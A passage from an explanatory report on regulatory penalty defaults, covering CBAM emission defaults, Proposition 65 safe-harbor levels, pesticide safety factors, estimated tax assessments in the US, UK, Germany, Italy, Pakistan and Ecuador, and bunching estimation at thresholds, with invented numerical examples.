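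A 10 percent mark-up raises the last default from 4.5 to 4.95 tonnes, and the 4-tonne mill now verifies. Only the dirtiest mill then uses the default, which rises to 5.5 tonnes. Verifying would save that mill only 0.5 tonnes, so it doesn't verify. It would verify with any mark-up above 12 percent, such as 30 percent.

The EU's defaults do not change in this way. The table compares the two systems, with the fixed default based on the average of all five mills. The mills' true emissions total 15 tonnes.

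| Mark-up | Moving default: mills that verify | Moving default: tonnes charged | Fixed default: mills that verify | Fixed default: tonnes charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| 10% | 4 | 15.5 | 2 | 12.9 |
| 30% | 5 | 15 | 3 | 13.8 |

With the fixed default, even the highest mark-up, 30 percent above the average, leaves the two dirtiest mills paying for 3.9 tonnes each instead of 4 and 5, so the total is too low. To get all five mills to verify, the EU would need a mark-up of more than 87 percent.

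The Commission must revise the defaults by December 2027 and plans to use data from the CBAM registry. Simply averaging the verified reports could make matters worse. In the example with a 30 percent mark-up, the three mills that verify average 2 tonnes, which would give a new default of 2.6. The two dirtiest mills would then pay even less, and the 2-tonne mill would no longer gain by verifying. To move the default in the right direction, the Commission would have to estimate a country's total emissions for the product, subtract those of the verified plants and average what is left.

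### Estimates for methane and steel

Cicala and colleagues' calculations for oil and gas wells drilled in the Permian Basin in 2019 suggest that the moving default matters a great deal. If the default were set at the average of all sites, about 65 percent of sites would certify their methane emissions, but this would bring almost no benefit over a uniform charge. The sites that certify first are already clean and have little methane left to cut, while the dirty ones pay the same as before.

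The first update would bring in another 20 percent of sites and raise the net benefit to about $300 million. If unravelling continued to the end, the benefit would be about $1.2 billion over the wells' first eight years, before the cost of certification. Cicala and colleagues estimate that cost at no more than about $100,000 a site, even with monthly visits, compared with a benefit of roughly $425,000. They call a programme that never updates its default "particularly unattractive", because it would pay to certify most of the wells and achieve little else.

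The results are less favourable for trade, because a foreign mill does not have to sell to the country with the charge. Cicala and colleagues modelled Brazilian steel exports to the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The table gives their 2022 estimates of the yearly gains over a baseline with a carbon tax inside the OECD and no border charge.

| Policy | Net benefit | Cut in emissions |
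|---|---|---|
| Charge all Brazilian exports at the average rate | $714 million | 5.6 million tonnes |
| Let mills certify, with no extra fee | $692 million | 6.3 million tonnes |
| Let mills certify, with the best fee | $866 million | 11.1 million tonnes |
| Tax carbon in Brazil as well | $1,212 million | 24.4 million tonnes |

Without a fee, voluntary certification is slightly worse than charging everyone the average. Enough clean mills certify to supply the whole export market, and the dirty ones expand to serve customers in Brazil, where there is no charge. Cicala and colleagues call this backfilling and put its cost at $228 million, more than the $150 million gained by shifting production to cleaner mills. Raising the default would not help, because the mills it applies to have already stopped exporting.

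Cicala and colleagues propose a certification fee that would keep some mills out. More reporting can leave the world worse off, which is awkward for a regulator that wants as much data as possible. Their numbers are rough, and they describe the exercise as a proof of concept. If abatement were 25 percent cheaper than they assumed, certification without a fee would do better than the uniform charge. In the abstract of their April 2026 version, they still report significant gains for methane but give no estimate for steel.

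The EU may be more exposed to backfilling than the OECD countries in the model because it is a smaller market, so a high-emission mill has more places to sell its steel without paying a border charge. Britain plans to introduce its own charge in January 2027, and Australia, Brazil, Canada and Taiwan are considering one. Each new charge would leave fewer markets without one and make the default harder to avoid.

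## Chemical safety presumptions in California and US pesticide law

California's Proposition 65 requires a business to give a public warning if it cannot prove that a chemical exposure is safe. The warning is the default that businesses try to avoid, whereas European importers try to avoid a default number. The law is Karkkainen's model case of a regulatory penalty default. Voters passed it in 1986, and it applies to businesses with ten or more employees and to substances that the state lists as causing cancer or harming reproduction. To avoid the warning, a business must show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed throughout their lives. For a chemical that harms reproduction, exposure must be at most one-thousandth of a level that has no observable effect.

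Once exposure is established, the law presumes that it is risky unless the defendant proves otherwise. In 2001 a court considered a lawsuit against dentists who had not warned patients about the mercury in fillings. According to a summary co-written by Ceniceros, the plaintiff admitted to having no evidence that the exposure was high enough to require a warning. The court ruled that the dentists had to prove the exposure was too low to require one.

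### How the law changed industry's interest in delay

Most American environmental laws require an agency to have evidence that a substance is harmful before restricting it, so a manufacturer can delay regulation by withholding its data. Karkkainen argues that Proposition 65 reversed this incentive. The duty to warn begins a year after California lists a chemical, even if nobody has determined a safe level. Until someone does, each business needs its own risk assessment and must be ready to defend it in court.

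California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) can end this uncertainty by publishing a safe harbor level, an exposure below which no warning is required. Companies that would normally resist a numerical limit therefore want one, and have a reason to give the state the data it needs to set it.

By the late 1990s OEHHA had set nearly 300 levels without a legal challenge. Karkkainen quotes a review panel that called the law's first decade "100 years of progress" by federal standards, which was a figure of speech, not a measured rate. Companies came to value the levels. In *California Court of Appeal Upholds Lead Safe Harbor Under Proposition 65* (2018), CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, celebrated the defeat of an environmental group that wanted OEHHA to withdraw its level for lead.

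The early pace did not last. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, report more than 300 levels for over 950 listed chemicals. Most chemicals still had none, although OEHHA had said in 2012 that it expected to set levels for more than 70 of them within two years.

Weak enforcement may explain some of the gaps. California listed diethanolamine, an ingredient in some cosmetics, in 2012. According to Bloomberg Government's *CA's Proposition 65 Safe-Harbor Level Adds Clarity for Businesses*, private enforcers have since accused cosmetics companies more than 1,400 times of failing to warn about it, but more than 1,300 of those notices date from January 2023 or later. Companies therefore faced little legal risk from the lack of a safe-harbor level in the first ten years.

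A company with enough at stake can also produce the evidence itself. Baxter, which makes medical products, persuaded a court that one chemical causes liver cancer in rats and mice through a mechanism that does not occur in humans. The California Court of Appeal upheld the ruling, which freed Baxter from having to warn about the chemical.

### When a warning is cheaper than testing

Most businesses have less to gain than Baxter. Let *c* be the cost of testing an exposure, and *q* the chance that the test shows it is safe. Let *A* be the cost of the cheapest alternative, which is either to post a warning, including any lost sales, or to remove the chemical. A business that tests first pays *c*, and still has to pay *A* if the result is bad. Testing is therefore worthwhile only when

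*qA* > *c*.

The table applies this to three invented businesses that could each have an exposure tested for $30,000.

| Business | Cost of warning | Cost of removing the chemical | Chance exposure is safe | Expected saving from testing (*qA*) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park with exhaust fumes | $500 | Impossible | 80% | $400 | Warn |
| Snack brand, trace of a chemical | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | 80% | $80,000 | Test |
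| Snack brand, more of the chemical | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $20,000 | Remove it |

Only one of the three produces information about risk. The car park posts a sign even though its air is probably safe, and the second snack brand changes its recipe without finding out how dangerous the old one was.

California has made warning an easy choice. OEHHA publishes approved wording that protects a business from lawsuits over its warning, and most businesses use it. A business that fails to warn risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. By contrast, a needless warning is something OEHHA merely discourages, according to its guidance page *What if there is no safe harbor level?*

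Warnings also drive away fewer customers as more businesses post them. If one car park in a city has a cancer warning, some drivers may go elsewhere, but if they all have one, no car park loses customers. Safe and dangerous car parks then post the same sign, an effect called pooling, and drivers can't use it to tell which are dangerous. Polsky and Schwarzman report that both supporters and critics of the law worry about over-warning.

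Factories cannot protect themselves from lawsuits so easily. A factory that pollutes the air has to decide who is exposed and how to reach them, and plaintiffs have successfully argued that newspaper notices and mass mailings missed the right people. Karkkainen therefore thinks the real penalty for polluters is legal uncertainty rather than the warning itself. David Roe, who co-wrote Proposition 65, reports that Californian air emissions of listed carcinogens fell by 85 percent from 1988 to 1997, compared with 50 percent nationally. Legal uncertainty might explain the difference, but other pollution rules and a federal programme that made factories publish their emissions may also have contributed.

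### Lawsuits and new recipes

Anyone can enforce the law, and a successful private plaintiff gets a quarter of the penalty as well as legal fees. Polsky and Schwarzman cite totals of more than 22,000 notices of intent to sue and more than 5,000 lawsuits. The company typically agrees to change its product or add a warning. If the state has set no safe level for a chemical, the settlement may set one. That level comes from bargaining and may not reflect any new science.

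A dissenting judge in the dentists' case called such settlements "judicial extortion", because proving an exposure safe can cost more than settling a baseless claim. One legal handbook estimates that private actions have affected 47,000 businesses, which have spent perhaps $1 billion on compliance. That would be about $21,000 each, but Polsky and Schwarzman point out that the handbook gives no source for the total.

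Many companies have removed the chemicals instead. Manufacturers took lead out of taps, ceramics, crystal glasses and the foil on wine bottles. Nearly 80 percent of the companies interviewed for a 2025 study by Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman said they had reformulated products to avoid a warning, according to Environmental Health News' *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals*. Firms that only posted a sign may have been less interested in being interviewed.

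Reformulation protects customers only if the replacement is safer. The law does not stop a company from switching to an equally harmful chemical that California has not listed. Such a company escapes the rule without reducing the risk, like a firm that reports just under a threshold.

The law has also produced information that never reaches the state. In the same interviews, 69 percent of respondents used Proposition 65 to request ingredient lists from their suppliers, according to Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows*. Some dropped suppliers that refused to change their formulas.

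It is harder to show that people are less exposed as a result. In *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues used national data on chemicals in people's bodies and found that exposure declined across the country after California listed a chemical. But companies tend to change a product everywhere, so the other states are a poor comparison group. Federal rules and changing tastes could also have caused the decline.

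Business lawyers object that the warnings mislead people. The law firm Steptoe's *OEHHA’s Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update* argues that a customer may conclude that a product will cause cancer when it contains only a harmless trace of the chemical. California exempted coffee in 2019 after widespread mockery of a proposed cancer warning. In 2020 a federal court blocked the warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, ruling that it forced companies to take sides in a scientific controversy. A company that expects an exemption or a court order blocking the warning has less reason to test.

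### The tenfold factor for children

Federal pesticide law builds its default into the calculation of tolerances, the limits EPA sets on how much of each pesticide may remain on each food. EPA starts from the highest dose that caused no harm in animal studies and usually divides it by 100. This combines a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than animals with another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added a further factor of ten to protect children, which EPA may change only if reliable data show that a different margin is safe for them.

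If the highest harmless dose in animals is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the usual limit for people is 0.1 milligrams. The children's factor reduces it to 0.01. A company that wants the higher limit needs evidence that children are no more vulnerable than the usual margin allows for.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted EPA's decisions in *Children and Pesticides* (2000) and again in a 2013 report on children's health.

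| Decisions | No extra factor | Threefold | Tenfold | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 up to March 2000 | 53% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| 412 from 1996 to 2012 | 61% | 14% | 22% | 3% |

In practice, the EPA has therefore usually departed from the legal default. Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont examined more than 700 decisions from 2006 to 2024 and found the tenfold factor in only 15 percent, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health*.

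The averages combine kinds of pesticide that EPA treated differently. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, reviewed EPA documents for the Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation. EPA applied the full tenfold factor to 11 of the 12 organophosphates in the review, which are insecticides that attack the nervous system. For other pesticides, it added a factor in only 12 or 13 percent of its assessments of exposure through food.

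### What companies supplied

EPA's early decisions gave companies a reason to fill gaps in their data. GAO found that EPA was most likely to apply the tenfold factor to a pesticide when studies were missing and there was evidence that the young were more vulnerable. When studies were missing but there was no such evidence, the factor was often smaller. A pesticide with neither problem usually got no extra factor.

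But a high rate of removal does not show that the factor led companies to do new studies. EPA already required tests on pregnant rats and rabbits and on two generations of rats before it would approve a pesticide for use on food, so many companies probably needed no further data to have the factor removed.

The clearest case of new research concerns pyrethroids, another group of insecticides. National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* explains that EPA treats the tenfold factor as the product of two factors of about three. One covers how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical, and the other covers what the chemical does once it reaches its target. In 2011 EPA decided it had enough data to drop the second. In 2019, after reviewing new studies, including work by the manufacturers' research group CAPHRA, it concluded it could also drop the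 first. Splitting the factor rewards a company for providing data on one part even if it cannot yet do so for the other.

Chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate, shows how such data can fall short. In 2016 an EPA assessment applied the tenfold factor. A year later, when EPA refused a petition to ban chlorpyrifos from food, it supported a factor of one with a study from the manufacturer, Dow AgroSciences. In the study, chlorpyrifos inhibited an enzyme in the nervous system at doses of 0.8 milligrams per kilogram a day in young female rats and 1.0 in adults. Naidenko objects that the study was unpublished, and that research on people had linked chlorpyrifos to harm in children. A small difference in one enzyme is also weak evidence of whether low doses affect a child's learning. A default leads companies to produce the evidence that the regulator accepts, which may not be the most important evidence.

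Environmental groups have also complained that EPA does not explain its decisions. In 2011 a federal court agreed in part with the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had challenged a threefold factor for the insecticide dichlorvos. EPA conceded that its shorthand "hid rather than elucidated its reasoning", wrote a longer explanation and kept the factor at three.

Industry has been more comfortable with the rule. Among the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2013 report, the academics were surprised by how often EPA reduced the factor, while the industry scientists said the decisions were generally what they expected. Their main criticism was that EPA could present the information more clearly.

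### What it costs to live with each default

A default pushes a company to produce data only if accepting the default would cost it more. Posting a warning costs a car park almost nothing. A pesticide maker may lose the right to sell its product for a particular crop, but only if people's actual exposure exceeds the lower limit. In the earlier example, if total exposure is 0.005 milligrams, the use is legal with or without the tenfold factor, and the company has no reason to pay for another study. If exposure is 0.05 milligrams, removing the factor would save the company the profit from every use that would otherwise have to stop.

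Most pesticides in EPA's early reviews seem to have met the new rules comfortably. Of the 1,833 tolerances EPA had reassessed by April 2000, 77.5 percent stayed the same. EPA officials told GAO that many of the old limits were already strict enough. However, the count did not include completed reviews of the organophosphates, where the factor was likely to matter most.

Some companies gave up a pesticide use instead of defending it. Manufacturers agreed to cancel more than 1,200 tolerances before EPA had finished assessing the pesticides. In many cases nobody used the pesticide on that crop any more, but in others the market was too small to justify the cost of further tests and fees.

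Other companies kept selling with the default in place. In 2005 EPA applied a threefold safety factor to the fungicide thiophanate-methyl because the data on it were incomplete. In 2014 EPA still applied that factor to long-term exposure through food, because it had no study of the chemical's effect on the developing thyroid.

The two laws also differ in who benefits from new data. A safe harbor level in California helps every business that uses the chemical, including those that contributed nothing to the research, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. A pesticide usually has only a few manufacturers, so they can share the cost more easily, as the pyrethroid makers did.

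## Estimated tax assessments and presumed income

When someone who owes income tax doesn't file a return, the tax authority has to work out the tax without their help. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) starts with forms from employers, banks and clients, which show the wages, interest and fees they paid. Its computers look for people who appear on those forms but have not filed. They found 14.7 million for 2022, according to *Agencywide Coordination Could Enhance the IRS's Approach to Nonfilers* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

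The IRS first sends up to two reminders. If the person still doesn't file, it may prepare a substitute for return, a tax calculation based mainly on the forms. An earlier audit, TIGTA's *A Significantly Reduced Automated Substitute for Return Program Negatively Affected Collection* (2017), describes the next steps. The first letter proposes an amount of tax and gives the person 30 days to file, accept the amount or explain why no return is due. The second allows 90 days to respond or go to court. After that, the IRS charges the proposed tax.

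The calculation leaves out most of what would lower the bill. It treats everyone as single or as married and filing separately, and allows only the standard deduction. If the file names a couple, the software keeps the first name and deletes the second, according to the IRS manual *5.18.1 Automated Substitute for Return (ASFR) Program* (2025). TIGTA attributes these choices to IRS policy, but the law also limits them. People can choose to itemise their deductions only on a return, so the IRS cannot do it for them, even if a bank has reported their mortgage interest.

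The table compares three invented people who each earned $80,000 in wages in 2024. It shows federal income tax before penalties and interest.

| Taxpayer | Tax on the substitute | Tax on an accurate return | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married, two young children, spouse has no income | $9,441 | $1,632 | $7,809 |
| Single, no other income | $9,441 | $9,441 | $0 |
| Single, with $40,000 of rental profit that nobody reports to the IRS | $9,441 | $18,339 | −$8,898 |

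If the parent's employer had already withheld $5,000, the substitute return would produce a bill for $4,441, while filing a return would produce a refund of $3,368. The substitute is conservative about deductions but not about income, because it includes only the income that someone else reported, so the landlord does better by not filing.

The parent can replace the substitute by filing a return, even after the IRS has charged the tax, and the IRS then cancels the excess. But taxpayers normally have to claim a refund within three years of the extended due date, according to The Tax Adviser, an accountancy magazine, so a parent who files too late can have the bill cancelled but lose the $3,368 refund.

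### Who files, and what happens to the tax

Many people file before they receive a substitute return. In the 2025 fiscal year the IRS sent 2.4 million first reminders and received about 405,000 returns after the first or second reminder, roughly one for every six first reminders. People who receive a substitute return have usually ignored these reminders. TIGTA cites an IRS estimate that 21 percent of people who receive one file before the IRS charges the tax, or 45 percent when the IRS is holding their refund from another year.

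The difference between 21 and 45 percent may show that people respond faster when the IRS already has their money. But everyone in the second group had recently claimed the refund by filing a return for another year, so they were probably more likely to file anyway.

From 2011 to 2014 the IRS charged nearly $34 billion through substitute returns. It later cancelled about $10 billion and collected about $11 billion, including tax that employers had already withheld. About $13 billion was neither cancelled nor collected. The share cancelled fell from 48 percent for cases closed in 2009–10 to 20 percent for those closed in 2015–16, although the later figure was likely to rise as more people filed their own returns.

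If a substitute return is a penalty default, cancelled tax is often a sign of success, because the IRS usually cancels the tax when the taxpayer's own return arrives. Critics of the programme treat cancellation as a sign of failure, but according to the manual, the programme's goal is to secure returns if possible and to create substitutes only when none arrive. A low cancellation rate could mean that the estimates were accurate, that people filed earlier or that they never responded.

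The cancellations still have a downside. In a random sample of 103 closed cases, TIGTA found 17 in which the IRS had cancelled the whole amount after the taxpayer filed, and in 10 of those it also paid a refund. TIGTA then recalculated the tax using earlier returns and other documents on file. By that calculation, nine of the 103 people would have been due a refund, and the substitute return had overstated their balance by an average of $5,688. Four of the nine still had a bill with the IRS's collection staff.

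A more accurate estimate is hard to make. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Automated Substitute for Return (ASFR) Program* describes how the IRS's internal watchdog wanted the agency to consider likely deductions when choosing cases. The IRS tested a model on 3,000 people who had filed in response to a substitute return for 2017. The model predicted that 1,842 of them would owe too little to be worth pursuing, but 932 of those owed enough. The sample included only people who filed, so it does not show how well the model would work for people who did not.

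The IRS also noted that the 2017 tax law raised the standard deduction and limited itemised ones. Many people now have fewer deductions to gain by filing, so the substitute penalises them less. Married people with one income still have a strong reason to file, as the example shows.

### Does the harsh figure cause people to file?

In *Individual Nonfilers and IRS-Generated Tax Assessments*, the IRS researchers Datta, Orlett and Turk tried to measure the substitute programme's effect. They took a 10 percent sample of eligible cases for 2007 to 2009, about 277,000 in all. Some cases went through the programme and others did not, partly because its budget changed from year to year.

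Among the people the programme dealt with, 28 percent paid something within three years, compared with 19 percent of those who received no treatment. After adjusting for differences between cases, Datta and colleagues estimated that the programme brought in an extra $672 or $1,640 per case, depending on the statistical method. It also raised the chance that a person would file on time two years later by 9 percentage points. The effect fell to 6 points after three years and 4 after four.

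The estimated effect on later filing depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without them, 33 percent of people in the programme filed on time two years later, compared with 37 percent of people outside it who still had not filed the missing return and 71 percent of those who had. The IRS did not assign cases at random, and people who filed the missing return on their own were probably more reliable to begin with.

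Even if the estimates are right, they only compare the programme with doing nothing, so they can't show whether a more generous substitute, or another letter with no figure in it, would have worked as well. The IRS could test the more generous substitute by sending a random group of married people a proposed bill that used joint status and comparing how many of them filed with how many did after the usual bill.

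The returns that do arrive may also be wrong. In a 2008 audit, TIGTA reviewed 53 late returns and found significant problems in four. It was concerned about high earners who submitted such returns to get their assessments cancelled. The landlord in the example could file a return that left out the rent, and the IRS would have no form to check it against.

The threat also became much less credible because *p*, the chance of facing the default, fell. The IRS sent about 1,061,000 of the 30-day letters in the 2009 fiscal year and only 25,000 in 2016, as it lost staff and moved others to different work.

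In February 2024 the IRS began a campaign aimed mainly at people with incomes of at least $400,000. By June 2025, the IRS had obtained a return or charged tax in 27 percent of the 111,566 cases that TIGTA examined. Another 35 percent had not moved past the first reminder. In March 2024, managers had asked for a delay because they were short of staff, and a hold in the computer system stayed in place until March 2026.

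The IRS could not tell the auditors how many returns or how much money its substitute assessments brought in, because it does not track their results separately from its other work on missing returns. An older audit, *The Internal Revenue Service Needs to Improve Its Coordinated Oversight*, found that the agency could not say how many substitute assessments were canceled or became uncollectible debts.

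### How harsh an estimate may be

British law lets the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), assess value added tax (VAT) "to the best of their judgment" when a business sends no return or an incorrect one. In *Argosy*, a 1971 appeal from Guyana, the judges read "best" as allowing some guesswork.

The leading British case is *Van Boeckel v Customs and Excise Commissioners*, decided in December 1980. HMRC's *Best judgement* summarises its principles for staff. Officials must have some material to base a decision on, consider the material they have fairly, act honestly and reach a decision that is reasonable and not arbitrary. They do not have to do the taxpayer's work. HMRC's *Powers of assessment* adds that best judgment is a reasonable process and does not have to produce "the most favourable conclusion".

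In *Rahman*, a 1998 case about a restaurant, the judge said an assessment is invalid only if it is dishonest, vindictive or capricious, a guess made without judgment, or wholly unreasonable. It is not invalid just because the tribunal would have chosen a different figure. Tribunals still use this test, as in the 2025 decision *Tony John Shepherd v The Commissioners for HMRC*.

A valid assessment can still be too high, and the taxpayer can ask the tribunal to reduce it. In *Pegasus Birds*, a case summarised in the magazine Taxation (2004), the taxpayer had pleaded guilty to serious fraud. The Court of Appeal decided that the taxpayer had to show the correct amount, and that the tribunal should have focused on finding that amount rather than on whether officials had used their best judgment. This preserves the incentive to produce records, because a business that disputes the estimate without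 evidence of the correct amount will probably have to pay it.

HMRC has a simpler way to get an income tax return. If none arrives, it can issue a determination of the tax due, which the taxpayer cannot appeal and can replace only by filing. The figure does not have to be harsh for this to work, but a taxpayer has no reason to replace one that is too low.

German law allows estimates to err further against the taxpayer. When the tax office cannot establish the facts, Section 162 of the Fiscal Code requires it to make an estimate, taking everything relevant into account. The courts require the result to be coherent, economically possible and plausible. If a business's books are unreliable, officials may add a safety margin (*Sicherheitszuschlag*) to its recorded sales to cover what is probably missing.

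In a decision of 20 December 2000 (I R 50/00), Germany's Federal Fiscal Court accepted that officials may estimate at the upper end of the plausible range when a taxpayer files no return, because the taxpayer may be hiding income. But they may not choose a figure they believe is too high in order to punish the taxpayer. German lawyers call this a *Strafschätzung*, or penalty estimate. Such an assessment can be void, meaning it never takes effect. An honest but badly mistaken estimate is usually only unlawful, so it becomes binding if the taxpayer does not object within a month. The court drew this distinction again in 2002 (X R 33/99).

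The two countries draw a similar line for similar reasons. An estimate is supposed to find the tax someone owes, so it has to have some connection with that person's income. Legislatures have created separate penalties for late or dishonest returns, with their own limits and rights of defence, and officials could avoid those safeguards by hiding a penalty inside the estimate. But if officials had to resolve every doubt in the taxpayer's favour, people could lower their tax by losing their records.

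A default can still get taxpayers to disclose information within these limits. Suppose the evidence suggests that a German shop made between €60,000 and €90,000, and officials choose €90,000. The shop pays 35 percent tax on each extra euro, and preparing a proper return costs €2,000.

| True profit | Tax saved by filing | Net gain from filing |
|---|---|---|
| €65,000 | €8,750 | €6,750 |
| €80,000 | €3,500 | €1,500 |
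| €88,000 | €700 | −€1,300 |
| €110,000 | −€7,000 | −€9,000 |

To make every owner file, officials would need an estimate above €115,000, which the evidence does not support. For the most profitable shops, the law relies instead on the duty to file, which continues after the estimate. An owner who deliberately stays silent so that the tax office charges too little can be guilty of tax evasion. Britain similarly allows a penalty of up to 30 percent when HMRC's VAT estimate is too low and the business does not tell HMRC within 30 days. These penalties can apply to people who would be better off under a lawful default, but only if officials later discover the true figure.

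### Italy's sector studies

Substitute returns are for people who file nothing, but many others file a return and leave out some of their income. To address this, Italy used sector studies (*studi di settore*) for the tax years from 1998 to 2017 to tell small businesses and self-employed professionals how much revenue it expected them to declare. At their height, the studies covered about 3.5 million taxpayers.

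The tax authority collected details such as floor area, staff, equipment and spending on supplies. Statisticians grouped similar businesses within each trade and selected the ones whose accounts looked consistent. They then used regression, which fits an equation to data, to estimate how much revenue went with each input. Free software called Gerico applied the results to each taxpayer's details and showed the presumed revenue before the taxpayer filed.

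Suppose, using invented numbers, that the equation for a type of café set presumed revenue at €1.30 for each euro spent on supplies, plus €35,000 for each worker and €400 for each square metre. A café with €60,000 of supplies, two workers and 80 square metres would have a presumed revenue of €180,000. If its books showed €150,000, the owner could add €30,000 to the return and pay tax on it. From the mid-2000s, the owner also owed a surcharge of 3 percent of the added amount if it was more than a tenth of recorded revenue, or €900 in this case.

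In exchange, the owner got some protection from further investigation. Under a 2006 law, if a return met the presumed figure, officials could not use indirect inferences to add revenue of up to 40 percent of the declared amount, with a maximum of €50,000. They could still use direct evidence such as hidden invoices. A 2011 law replaced this protection with others, including a shorter period for audits, for taxpayers whose data also passed consistency checks.

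If the café's true revenue was €220,000, declaring €180,000 left €40,000 untaxed, which was within the limits of the 2006 protection. The owner had good reason to add €30,000 but no more. An honest owner whose café took in €165,000 had to either pay tax on €15,000 it had not earned or explain the difference to officials.

In December 2009, Italy's highest court for tax cases ruled (in judgment 26635 and three others) that declaring less than the presumed figure did not by itself prove evasion. Officials had to invite the taxpayer to explain, and then show why the study fitted that particular business. The figure was therefore a rebuttable presumption, though an honest owner could have to spend time and pay an accountant to rebut it.

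Declarations clustered at the presumed figure. Official statistics distinguished taxpayers whose books already showed enough revenue from those who reached the figure only by adding revenue to their returns. Those who added revenue were a substantial minority, and their totals matched the software's figure because declaring more would have raised their tax and gained them nothing. The taxpayers whose books already showed enough are harder to interpret, because owners who knew the target could arrange their books during the year to meet it.

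Business owners could also lower their presumed revenue. If the café owner bought €10,000 of supplies for cash and left them out of the accounts, the presumed revenue fell by €13,000. The studies could therefore make the data on supplies worse while raising declared revenue. The inaccurate data would then enter the next version of the equation, although selecting consistent accounts was meant to limit this.

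Italy introduced the studies trade by trade, which would let researchers compare trades already covered with those not yet covered. Higher declared revenue in the covered trades would show that the studies raised tax payments. To find out whether the studies also improved the data, researchers would need an independent measure of sales, such as card payments or full audits of randomly chosen businesses.

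From 2018 Italy replaced the studies with reliability scores from 1 to 10. Taxpayers can still raise their score by declaring more revenue, and those with at least 8 receive benefits such as fewer checks. The target is now a score instead of a presumed revenue, but many taxpayers still have a reason to declare just enough extra revenue to reach it.

### Pakistan's minimum profit margin

Pakistan's tax on companies provides better evidence of how much declarations respond. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) uses tax returns from the late 2000s. Most companies in the study had to pay 35 percent of their profit or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was higher. In effect, the law presumed a profit of at least 1.43 percent of turnover, because 35 percent of 1.43 is 0.5.

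A company with a turnover of 100 million rupees therefore paid at least 500,000 rupees in tax. If its true profit was 5 million, it could cut its tax by inventing costs until its declared profit fell to 1.43 million. Inventing costs beyond that point would save no tax and would make an audit riskier.

Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues found a large excess of companies declaring profits close to 1.43 percent of turnover. Companies that paid a 20 percent profit tax clustered around 2.5 percent instead, where the profit tax and the minimum tax were equal for them. When the government suspended the minimum tax for a year, the excess disappeared. True profit margins seem unlikely to follow the tax rules so closely, so most of the clustering was probably a change in what companies reported.

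The researchers estimated that taxing turnover instead of profit reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income. Under the minimum tax, some companies that would have declared almost no profit declared a margin of 1.43 percent, which may have been closer to the truth. But a tax official could not tell from that figure whether a company's real margin was 2 percent or 10 percent. The rule was also hard on companies that really did earn little. If the company in the example had made a profit of 500,000 rupees, it would have paid all of it in tax.

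### More revenue on paper

A study in Ecuador shows how a tax return can match the official figure without becoming much more accurate. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examined what happened when the tax authority wrote to companies that had declared less revenue than other sources indicated. Companies that corrected their returns declared more revenue, and they tended to match the authority's figure when the letter stated it.

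They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A company that added $10,000 of revenue therefore added only about $400 of taxable profit. Some of the extra costs may have been real, since a company that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them. But the authority had good information on revenue and much less on costs, and the companies adjusted the part of the return that it could not easily check.

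To tell better data from a number chosen to avoid scrutiny, a tax authority has to check the rest of the return and ask for the records behind the revenue figure. Looking at revenue alone would have made the letters seem very effective. A company that copied its figure from a letter may not have the invoices that a company correcting a real omission could produce.

One advantage of Italy's adjustments was that the owner entered the extra revenue on a separate line, so officials could see how much of the total came from the business's own records and how much from the presumption. Returns in Pakistan and Ecuador had no such line and looked the same whether a company had measured its figure or copied the official one.

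## Reports that gather just below a threshold in tax, procurement and banking

Far more of the Pakistani companies declared profits close to 1.43 percent of turnover than declared nearby margins. Economists measure a cluster like this by comparing the reports people filed with the reports they would probably have filed without the rule. They use the same method at a notch, where the burden jumps.

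### Counting the excess

Researchers first sort the reports into narrow bins, such as one for every €100,000 of revenue, and count the reports in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold, where people may have changed their figures. Extending the curve across the gap gives an expected count for each bin they left out. The excess mass, *B*, and the missing mass, *M*, are

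*B* = sum of (observed − expected) over the bins just below the threshold

*M* = sum of (expected − observed) over the bins just above it.

The table uses invented numbers for a threshold of €6 million.

| Reported revenue (€ million) | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7–5.8 | 106 | 112 | +6 |
| 5.8–5.9 | 103 | 121 | +18 |
| 5.9–6.0 | 100 | 146 | +46 |
| 6.0–6.1 | 97 | 62 | −35 |
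| 6.1–6.2 | 94 | 71 | −23 |
| 6.2–6.3 | 91 | 79 | −12 |

Here *B* and *M* are both 70, as they should be if firms moved across the threshold and none left the data. Researchers often assume that the two match and widen the gap in the curve until they do.

The bins below the threshold have an average expected count of 103 firms, so the excess equals 0.68 of a bin, or €68,000. This is an estimate of how far firms were willing to lower their figure to stay below the threshold, averaged over those that did and those that did not. In the first bin above the threshold, 62 of the expected 97 firms stayed. If the same share stayed in the other bins, the firms that responded were willing to lower their figure by about €188,000.

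The method does not identify which firms moved. Of the 379 firms just below the threshold, 309 would have been there anyway. The method also depends on the curve being right. Some of a cluster near €6 million could come from people rounding their figures.

### Spanish companies below €6 million

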